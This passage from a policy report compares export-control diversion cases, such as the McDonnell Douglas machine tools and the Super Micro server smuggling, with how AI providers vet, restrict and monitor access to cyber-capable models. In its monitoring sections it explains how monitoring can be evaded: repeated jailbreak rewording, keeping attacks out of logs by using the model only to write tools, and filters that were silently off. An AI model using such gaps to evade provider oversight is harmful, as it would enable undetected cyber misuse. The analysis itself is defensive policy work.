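OpenAI was about to release GPT‑5.6 while Anthropic was negotiating. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that only a small group of trusted partners would get the model at first, through its API and Codex. The government had asked for this after OpenAI showed it the model's capabilities and the release plan. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company told the government about the partners' participation. Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved the partners, which would mean that officials were choosing OpenAI's customers.

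OpenAI judged that GPT‑5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI complied with the request but criticised it in the same announcement, saying such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. The restricted period lasted 13 days, until the wider release on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

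The government did have a procedure in preparation. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, called for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes what a developer may do under it:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
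- choose those partners together with the government.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but Kessler's testimony makes the scheme look less voluntary. According to S&P Global, when he was asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that any company staying outside the scheme knows BIS can restrict its models. A company that saw Anthropic lose its two best models within hours has a strong reason to volunteer.

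The White House said in August that it had completed the framework on time, but did not disclose its contents. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and that the benchmarks for cyber capability are classified. Wilson Sonsini had already warned that developers could do little to contest a decision that a model is covered, because the record is classified and no standard is defined.

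In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls. The headline's phrase "morally binding" fairly describes the agreement, which leaves developers to regulate themselves.

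The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether a participating developer could still share a model with a foreign government. A radar exporter, by contrast, can look up the equivalent rules for its product before it applies.

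## Diversion: how licensed goods and restricted models reach others

The June order against Anthropic was based partly on the risk of diversion, which export officials have dealt with in physical goods for decades. By then, a restricted Claude model had leaked once, through a contractor.

### How diversion happens

A false end user orders goods in its own name, intending to pass them on to someone else. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a case in Tampa in which US prosecutors allege that the company Janford Realtor acted as the buyer for Nvidia chips bound for China and had never completed a property deal.

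A real end user can also pass goods on. A factory may need most of what it ordered and sell the rest to a sister company. The Wisconsin Project feared this would happen under Validated End-User status. The application may be entirely true when the buyer signs it, so stricter vetting would not necessarily prevent the resale.

Sometimes licensed goods stay where they should but are used for a purpose the license didn't approve. A five-axis machine tool, which cuts complicated shapes in metal, can be used to make parts for a fighter as easily as for an airliner, so an inspector who only counted the machines would miss the change.

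Freight companies, warehouses and repair firms also handle controlled goods, though they are not the approved recipients, and someone there can let the goods reach an unapproved user. With software, the equivalent is often a contractor whose staff have logins.

Real cases tend to mix these forms, and it can take investigators years to establish which of them they are looking at.

### The McDonnell Douglas machine tools

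In 1992, the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas agreed to build 40 airliners in China with CATIC, a state company that bought equipment for both military and civil aviation. McDonnell Douglas was also closing a factory in Columbus, Ohio, which had made parts for the B‑1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. CATIC agreed to buy surplus equipment for $5.4 million, including 19 machine tools that needed export licences.

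CATIC said it would put the tools in a new machining centre in Beijing and use them to make airliner parts. One of the tools was a stretch press, a large machine that shapes metal. In April 1994, CATIC's American subsidiary, TAL Industries, certified that the press would stay in a Beijing warehouse until the centre was ready.

US officials had several warnings before they approved the sale. The military's Joint Staff recommended refusal because it thought the tools were very likely to end up with the Chinese army. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the tools offered more capacity than building 40 airliners required, and in July a magazine reported that China would build only 20. Informants had also obtained a list of the Columbus equipment on which another Chinese aircraft factory, not part of the application, had circled the items it wanted.

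The Commerce Department granted the licences in September 1994 with the other agencies' agreement, and attached 14 conditions. CATIC had to store the tools in one place until the centre was finished, and McDonnell Douglas had to report any change of location.

In February 1995, CATIC and TAL had the press shipped to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, more than 800 miles south of Beijing. The company made military aircraft and cruise missile components as well as civilian products. Six of the 19 tools went there, nine were at two sites in the port of Tianjin, and four had not yet left the United States.

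The exporter, McDonnell Douglas, discovered the breach when CATIC told it in late March 1995 that the six tools were in Nanchang, still in their crates. It told Commerce on 4 April. Two McDonnell Douglas representatives visited in August and found the press out of its crate and partly assembled. The building's doors were all too small for the press, so Nanchang must have put up the building around it. The trenches for the power cables had been dug, but the cables were not yet connected.

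Commerce did not open a case until November, six months after the company's report. It refused to let the tools stay in Nanchang, and in 1996 CATIC moved them to an approved factory in Shanghai. GAO, which investigated for Congress, concluded that no one had been able to misuse the tools before the move.

TAL pleaded no contest to making false statements in a licence application, according to the Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity* (2001). In 2001 it received a $1 million criminal fine, a civil penalty of $1.32 million and a ten-year ban on exporting, and CATIC received a five-year ban, suspended in full as long as it obeyed the rules.

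McDonnell Douglas, by then part of Boeing, paid a $2.12 million civil penalty that November, the maximum for the alleged violations. The Department of Commerce accused it of making false statements about the end use and end user, and of breaking its licence conditions (*Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas*, 2001). Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges. Boeing (2001) maintained that the civil charges would at most have held McDonnell Douglas, as the licence holder, strictly accountable for the application's contents.

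The fines totaled $4.44 million, less than CATIC had paid for the equipment, and the last came more than six years after the tools reached Nanchang.

CATIC said it needed another use for the tools because a joint venture to run the machining centre had fallen through. It had negotiated with an American parts maker about such a venture, which gives this explanation some support. But Nanchang staff had helped to pack equipment in Ohio, and the McDonnell Douglas visitors thought the new building had been years in the planning. For the press, at least, TAL did not contest that it knew the storage address was false when it signed.

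McDonnell Douglas admitted that it had never asked for floor plans or drawings of the machining centre. Asking for them would have been an easy way to test whether the stated end use was real. Anthropic applies a similar test when it asks small security firms for a redacted contract or test report.

### Nvidia servers and a warehouse of replicas

The Super Micro prosecution is a much larger case, and investigators have described it in unusual detail. The account below comes from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but most of the account is still allegation.

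A company in Southeast Asia ordered these servers as if for its own use, and nobody applied for a licence to send them to China. Prosecutors say Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, directed the orders. They and the buyer's executives allegedly produced false records so that Super Micro's compliance staff would accept the buyer as the end user.

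The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The group allegedly had thousands of non-working replica servers made to deceive inspectors. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers on a visit in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real ones were already in China. The group then prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded a broker and the third defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, moving labels and serial numbers onto them. Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

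The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first led investigators to the scheme. It brought charges in March 2026, at most about two years after the purchases began.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw denies the charges, and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

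McDonnell Douglas's representatives discovered the diversion in Nanchang by insisting on seeing the machine. Super Micro's auditors saw thousands of machines but were allegedly fooled because they counted the equipment without checking that it worked. Switching on a random sample would have been a better test.

Other prosecutions describe similar methods on a smaller scale:

- A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.
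- In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers at US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
- In another, 400 Nvidia chips reached China before law enforcement stopped two further attempts, Fortune (2026) reports.
- On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) gives the value of the servers involved.

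Prosecutors can only bring cases they discover, so these cases cannot show what share of exports smugglers divert. Diversion also leads to wider controls, which require honest buyers to apply for licences too. According to EconoTimes, Commerce said in November that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

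### The Mythos Preview leak

Anthropic meant Claude Mythos Preview only for its Glasswing partners. A small group gained access without permission on 7 April 2026, the day the model was announced, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report of 21 April. The group, from a private online chat for collecting information about unreleased models, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. An employee of an Anthropic contractor appears to have been involved.

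Anthropic confirmed in April that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

The group said its motive was curiosity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that, according to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but had used it continuously and still had access. The unauthorised use therefore lasted at least about two weeks.

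Two weeks would be fast for an export case, but the same delay matters far more with a model. The stretch press had been in China for months and still had no electricity, so the two governments had time to have it moved. A model can be used as soon as someone has access to it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete exploits by morning.

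David Lindner, the head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports his general point. If each of n people has a probability p of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% with 100 people and 95% with 3,000. If p is only 0.01%, the chance with 3,000 people is still 26%.

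Capping the number of users at each organisation reduces the risk of a leak there more than it reduces the risk across the whole programme. On the same assumption, Anthropic's cap of 75 users for Red Team Access would give one organisation a 7% chance of a leak, but 40 organisations of that size would again have 3,000 users in total.

However, the leak reportedly came through a supplier to Anthropic rather than one of the partners. It could still have happened if Anthropic had chosen its partners more carefully or chosen fewer of them, so a provider needs to scrutinize its own contractors as closely as its customers.

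Lindner also concluded that if an online chat group could break in, China must already have done so. Lindner offered no evidence of this, but a foreign intelligence service would have had far more resources than the group and no reason to show a journalist what it had done.

Ordinary access also reaches unauthorized users. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a large grey market that resells Claude to users in China, where Anthropic does not offer it.

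### Rules against passing access on

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie an exemption to a particular account and forbid the customer to share it. OpenAI's customers may not resell their access, relay other people's requests through an approved account (proxying), embed the access in another product or give outside users access in any other way. They may use the exemption only in the organisation, workspace and project that OpenAI approved. A company that also runs a public service on OpenAI's models must keep that service separate from its internal projects and relax safeguards only in the internal ones.

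A security firm with OpenAI's exemption can use the model on someone else's systems if it has explicit authorisation to test them, but it cannot let the client use the model. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for companies that want to build the model into services for customers.

Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product that a customer offers to its own clients. It recognises three kinds:

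- In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate Claude and review the results, and the client never sees the model's raw output.
- In a constrained product, clients use software built for defensive work but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for Defense Access and with data retention on.
- In an unconstrained product, clients could prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

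For the first two, the applicant has to explain how the service works and name a company officer who signs off on it.

Under Anthropic's rules, an outside firm that does testing for a company should apply in its own name, so that Anthropic vets the people who will actually use the model. On Anthropic's developer platform, a customer that exceeds the user limit for either of the higher tiers loses the exemption in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

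| Form of diversion | How it could happen with a model | Main rule against it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False end user | A front company passes vetting for someone else | Identity and business checks | A genuine registration can hide the real owner |
| Onward transfer | An approved firm sells access or builds it into a product | Bans on resale; approval for each service | Staff can enter an outsider's requests as their own |
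| Changed purpose | A tester turns from a client's systems to a rival's | Work only on authorised systems | The provider may not know who owns the target |
| Supplier or contractor | A contractor's employee shares access | Testing firms apply in their own name | The provider's own suppliers do not go through the programme |

The rules on resale are probably the easiest to enforce, because a reseller needs many customers to make money, whose requests would look different from one security team's work. An approved employee who runs a few prompts for a friend would be very hard to notice. Data retention helps only if the requests themselves look suspicious.

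Account-bound access also makes diversion less attractive. A smuggler who gets a server to China can sell it and disappear, and the server keeps working. Someone who sells access to a hosted model has to keep the account open for as long as the buyer wants to use it, and the provider can close it at any time.

### Outputs that have already left

Closing an account does not remove what the model has already written. An exploit, for example, is an ordinary file that runs without the model. CATIC could move the machine tools to Shanghai, and officials could confirm that they had arrived, but nobody can establish how many copies of a file exist or whether anyone has deleted them.

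A user can also pass on something dangerous without copying an exploit. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. A sentence or two about where to look could have been enough for a skilled attacker to find it. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and a list of them would have been very valuable to an attacker before the fixes came out.

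Findings and exploits lose much of their value once the software maker issues a patch and people install it. Patching works much like a recall of a physical product, although computers that nobody updates stay exposed. A large backlog of unpatched flaws is therefore a risk in itself. Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws, and a leaked report on any one of them could have helped an attacker until it was patched.

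Red Team Access covers building general attack tools. These can stay useful for longer than tools that exploit one particular flaw, because no single patch would make them obsolete.

The companies' rules cover access in much more detail than outputs. Anthropic comes closest to controlling outputs. It bars managed services from showing clients raw output and requires staff to review the work first, which lets them remove an exploit the client does not need. But the finished report may still have to describe the flaw and prove it is real, and the firm's staff have seen everything the model produced.

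Providers could forbid approved users from sharing any outputs, but this would block vulnerability disclosure, which Wassenaar's members exempted from their controls.

A more practical measure is to give users only the outputs their work requires, as Claude Security does, though even a description of a flaw can help a capable attacker.

Stored records can also limit the damage after a leak. If a provider has kept the prompts and answers from a compromised account, it can work out which flaws the intruders learned about and warn the software makers before anyone exploits them. If the customer had zero data retention, the provider would have to rely on whatever records the customer had kept.

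## Checking how approved users use what they were given

BIS checks whether foreign buyers are using exports as agreed mainly by sending someone to look. An AI provider can instead search a log of every request, if the customer lets it keep one. That should make checking much easier, but auditors of BIS's checks found that many failures happened in the office, before or after the visit, and a provider could make the same mistakes with its logs.

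### From selection to follow-up

An end-use check has five steps, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which concerns exports that might reach Russia or Belarus.

A specialist at BIS searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and chooses exports to check. These can include exports that needed no licence. Once a supervisor approves the choice, BIS notifies the foreign government or the company and works with the US embassy to arrange a visit. An export control officer then goes to where the goods should be, looks for the whole shipment, compares its actual use with the stated one and notes any evasive answers.

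The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist enters the results in BIS's case system, where a supervisor decides the final rating. The last step is follow-up, which depends on that rating:

| Rating | Meaning | Required follow-up | Russia-related checks, fiscal years 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is complying with the licence and the export rules | None | 544 |
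| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion | Add the buyer to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company | Add the buyer to the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List | 94 |

The watch list alerts licensing staff when the same company appears in a later application. The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, and these parties face tighter restrictions.

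In those two years, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. Two agents based in the United States travelled to countries the officers didn't cover.

### How many exports get a visit

BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Exporters sent 9,349,553 shipments there in the same period, so BIS selected about one in 14,600 for verification, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The yearly number of verifications ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

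BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction, and many of the others, such as farm products, don't need a security check. That is fair, so licences are probably a better yardstick. BIS approved 17,801 licences for exports to China in the fiscal years 2018 to 2022, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). That is about 3,560 a year, compared with an average of 128 checks a year, or about one check for every 28 licences. This ratio is rough because the periods only partly overlap and some checks may have covered unlicensed goods.

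The rate was somewhat higher two decades earlier. GAO counted 428 completed post-shipment checks in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, against 7,680 licences for countries such as China, India and Russia, or about one check for every 18 licences.

A small number of visits could still be effective if BIS chose them well. But the inspector general's staff interviewed the eight specialists who selected the Russia-related checks, and most did not say whether they used BIS's document on targeting priorities. One was not familiar with it. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. None had done a risk assessment for their region. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

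The inspector general recommended that BIS determine how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would pressure officers to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already sets a yearly target for checks.

### How much a rating proves

Of the 676 Russia-related checks, 132 (nearly 20%) ended without a favourable rating, and BIS cited this as evidence that its checks work. But officers found signs of a violation in only 38 cases, or 5.6% of all the checks. The other 94 were unverified, which means that BIS could not establish what had happened.

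Specialists choose shipments that look risky, so these percentages don't estimate how often buyers divert American goods overall. The rate among all exports may be much lower, though the rate in places that officers can't visit could be higher than the checks suggest.

The auditors also struggled to confirm the ratings. They reviewed 157 of the checks, including every unfavourable and unverified one, and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these. For seven, they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

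A favourable rating may also mean less than it seems to. In its 2004 study, GAO found 62 favourable ratings for goods that no agent had seen. In 104 of the 428 checks, agents visited the importer's office instead of the company using the goods. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had bought thermal cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere, so the agents accepted the company's account and gave a favourable rating.

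American officials paid even less attention to compliance with licence conditions. Nearly all the licences for these countries had conditions, such as a ban on military use, which other departments had often requested before agreeing to the sale. GAO spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that American officials had checked. Nine said the officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions, and one Indian company produced the sales contract when asked for them.

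Most of the agents would have struggled to check the conditions anyway. More than three-quarters of the 26 who replied to a GAO survey had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields that made up 89% of the checks. A proper inspection was possible but expensive. To check one licence for chipmaking tools, Commerce assembled a team of engineers, trained them for a day and took them to China, where they confirmed that the company had followed the conditions.

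These findings are more than 20 years old, and exporters must now pass on licence conditions in writing, as GAO recommended. The 2026 audits mainly examined selection, records and follow-up, so they don't show whether officers have become better at checking conditions.

### China's limits on visits

A foreign government can also restrict whom officers visit. When GAO did its study, China limited the number of post-shipment checks each year and required American officials to follow a set procedure for each one. Russia and Hong Kong did not require advance notice. India had refused access to some sites but became more open in 2003.

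China reached an agreement with the United States on visits in 2004 but kept control over access, and in 2007 it banned hosting foreign investigators without permission. BIS may therefore find it hardest to check the buyers it most wants to see. Advance notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as in the Super Micro case, where replica servers were allegedly put on display.

AI providers can examine an account without asking a foreign government or telling the customer, and the customer can't alter the provider's record of a request.

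### Results that nobody acted on

Of the 642 checks in China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open in the case system months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million. In most of the other 76 cases, someone had done the check, but the specialist had not rated it and sent it to a supervisor. BIS allows ten days for this when the result is favourable and five when it isn't. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight of those for at least two years.

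As a result, specialists failed to open investigative leads after five checks and left Chinese parties off the watch list after 13. BIS managers learned of the 99 open cases from the auditors. The case system doesn't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each record to see whether it is overdue.

The Russia-related checks had similar gaps. Seven of the 38 unfavourable results had no investigative lead. After the 94 unverified results, specialists added 26 parties to the watch list promptly and 53 at least two months late, but had not added the other 15. The longest delay was 706 days, and BIS added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them. Until a company is on the list, it can apply for more American goods without the extra scrutiny that BIS has decided it needs.

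BIS blamed the delays on its workload after the new sanctions on Russia, but the inspector general had already reported in 2020 that some checks stayed open for years. BIS responded to that report with written guides, which explained only how to enter data.

In its reply to the China audit, BIS rejected the conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action", saying that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It agreed to have supervisors track each check until it closes.

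Even with better tracking, an agency would still have to decide how much weight to give an unfavourable check. In 2004, a senior Commerce official told GAO that such a check was the opinion of two individuals. Officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with an unfavourable check.

### Technology that leaves no shipment to inspect

Know-how is harder to check than a machine tool because it may leave nothing for an officer to find. The inspector general's 2024 audit examined this problem in deemed exports. When the United States restricted advanced chip technology in October 2022, an exemption let companies share it without a licence with Chinese nationals they employ in the United States. Sending it to China remains illegal.

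BIS relies partly on the companies to control who sees the technology. It argued that they have good reason to, since a leak could ruin their business or lead to prosecution. But senior officials told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that BIS has no programme for assessing whether the companies' controls work.

The inspector general accepted the exemption but asked for a plan to reduce the risk. BIS first declined, citing public comments that supported the exemption. Those comments mostly addressed whether to require licences, and BIS had not asked commenters about a plan. In August 2024, BIS accepted the recommendation and said it would contact the companies concerned.

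AI providers rely on customers in much the same way when they accept an attestation about background checks or managed laptops. Unlike BIS, they can also monitor how customers use the technology.

### Monitoring a hosted model

Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days under a policy that took effect with the release of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why checking each request separately isn't enough. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. An espionage campaign may also consist of many requests that look unremarkable until someone reads them together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's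 software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

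OpenAI also stores monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if required by law or reasonably necessary to prevent harm. When OpenAI finds a violation, it may warn the user, restrict the account or close it, depending on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

Stored data is particularly useful against account theft, which was the larger source of bad accounts in the earlier worked example. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

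A provider can therefore screen every request, while BIS visits a tiny share of buyers. But automatic screening can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Like BIS's managers, Anthropic had assumed that a routine check was happening. It thought it very unlikely that the failure had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

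### Customers who keep their own data

Many companies can't easily let a provider keep their data. A bank or law firm may have promised its clients confidentiality, or rules may limit who can see certain records. Both AI companies therefore allow some customers zero data retention, and both have developed ways to look for patterns in data the customer holds.

Anthropic announced its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, and planned to phase it in from the autumn. The customer stores recent prompts and answers in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Any warning goes to the customer, whose own staff review it. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready.

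OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, but not the text that triggered it, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it. If the customer wants to appeal, it can show OpenAI the relevant text.

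| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and answers | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard rule for its most capable models | Anthropic or the cloud platform, for 30 days | Flagged conversations |
| OpenAI's standard rule | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Flagged content |
| Zero data retention alone | Nobody at the provider | At most, the results of automatic checks on single requests |
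| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No review by Anthropic's staff required |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Category and severity of alerts |

These arrangements also affect approved users. OpenAI requires customers who want GPT‑6 Cyber with zero data retention to set up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated warnings, but Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support that review. For now, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can join the program and get a less restricted model. Others have to wait, even if they are willing to let Anthropic store their data.

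Sending warnings to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief or a single dishonest employee, because the customer wants to stop them and knows what its staff should be doing. If the customer itself is the attacker, it learns from the warning that the monitoring has detected something. OpenAI would at least receive an alert in that case. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what it would learn from a warning, or whether it could suspend the account on that basis.

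OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff can then read flagged content, but OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before the withdrawal. Like the notice before an end-use check, this is fair to honest customers, but it also gives anyone misusing the model time to change their behaviour.

### What a provider cannot learn from logs

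Suppose two approved testers ask a model to break into the same kind of web server, but only one has a signed contract with the server's owner. If neither mentions a contract, the logs may be identical.

OpenAI's policy forbids even dual-use work that lacks authorisation or is "in excess of granted authorization". Whether a tester has broken that rule depends on their written authorisation, which OpenAI may never see. A promise the tester made when applying for access doesn't help a reviewer judge a particular attack six months later.

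A provider could run spot checks like those used in export control. It could choose a few tests from the logs, ask the customer for the signed authorisation, and contact the system's owner to confirm it. This would be much cheaper than sending an officer to Nanchang. The published rules for the two programmes don't mention such checks. The checks would work best where the provider can read the logs, but a customer with zero data retention could still supply a list of its recent tests.

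Logs are also of limited use once the user has the answer. If the model writes an exploit and the user runs it elsewhere, the provider has no record of the target or the result. The provider knows more when the model carries out the attack itself as an agent, because the commands and the server's replies pass through the model. A careful attacker could therefore keep the attack out of the logs by using the model only to write tools and running them separately.

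The 30-day limit makes late investigations harder. A victim may discover a break-in months after the attacker asked for the exploit. If no system flagged the request at the time, the evidence that could connect it to the attack will have been deleted. Keeping everything for years would help investigators but create a large store of sensitive security findings that attackers would want to steal.

False alarms are another problem, because approved users' honest work looks so much like an attack. The earlier worked example had 9,485 approved accounts, of which 13 were in the wrong hands after a year. Suppose monitoring flags 90% of the bad accounts and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag about 12 bad accounts and 189 honest ones, so about one flagged account in 17 would be bad. If ordinary penetration testing caused 10% of honest accounts to be flagged, only about one flagged account in 82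 would be bad.

In general, with A approved accounts, b of them bad, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged accounts that are bad is:

db / (db + f(A − b))

When b is this small, catching more of the bad accounts barely raises the share of flagged accounts that are bad. Catching all 13 in the first case would raise it only from about 5.8% to 6.4%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 11%. Reviewers therefore need information that separates honest testers from attackers, such as a list of the systems each customer may test.

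A correct warning is useful only if someone acts on it in time. GPT‑6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network in hours, so a reviewer who took the five days BIS allots to process a bad result would be far too late.

### Missing figures on misuse

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many approved users it has caught misusing a less restricted model, or how many exemptions it has withdrawn for that reason. Anthropic publishes enforcement figures every six months, but they cover all its services together.

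The misuse cases that Anthropic (2026) described in its September threat report don't provide the missing information, because the model used doesn't show whether a user had an exemption. The cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026 and involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of these is a Mythos model, but the Cyber Verification Program covered several Opus and Sonnet models at the time, so the absence of Mythos models doesn't show that the danger lies with ordinary users.

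The most useful figures would be the number of approved accounts, the number flagged, and the number in which reviewers confirmed misuse, with stolen accounts counted separately. But a low number of confirmed cases could mean either that approved users behave well or that the provider misses most of the misuse. BIS has the same difficulty, and its inspector general says BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

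By reviewing a random sample of approved accounts as well as the flagged ones, a provider could estimate misuse without depending on its own warning system. If reviewers examined 300 accounts and found no misuse, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved accounts were misusing the model, provided they would have recognised misuse when they saw it. Random reviews would be a poor way to catch attackers, however. With 13 bad accounts among 9,485, a sample of 300 would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

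## Abuse by people with approved access

The worked example on vetting counted accounts that impostors had obtained or thieves had taken over. It left out authorised users who misuse their access. These users may work for an approved organisation, a government or the AI company itself. Both the employer and the provider can monitor staff at an approved organisation. Government officials answer mainly to other officials, and an AI company's leaders may run the controls that should restrain them.

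### An executive who sold exploits

Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws in widely used software and writes exploits for them, which it sells only to the US government and its allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, admitted in October 2025 that he had stolen eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The broker, Operation Zero, advertises the Russian government as a customer.

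Few applicants for a safeguard exemption would look more trustworthy than Williams. He had served in Australia's air force reserve and worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws largely on court records, reports that his team at the directorate examined products for use on classified networks. Such work normally requires a security clearance, though the directorate would not say whether he still held one, according to The Nightly's *Peter Williams*. By 2016 he had joined one of the firms that became Trenchant, about six years before his first known sale, so a background check when he joined could not have uncovered his crimes.

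Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see all the network's data and activity logs. He copied code to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of it. The inquiry found no breach of the network, apart from a former employee who had improperly used an isolated device to go online. A few months later, Williams suspended one of the company's developers during a video call. Trenchant then fired the developer, who denies taking anything.

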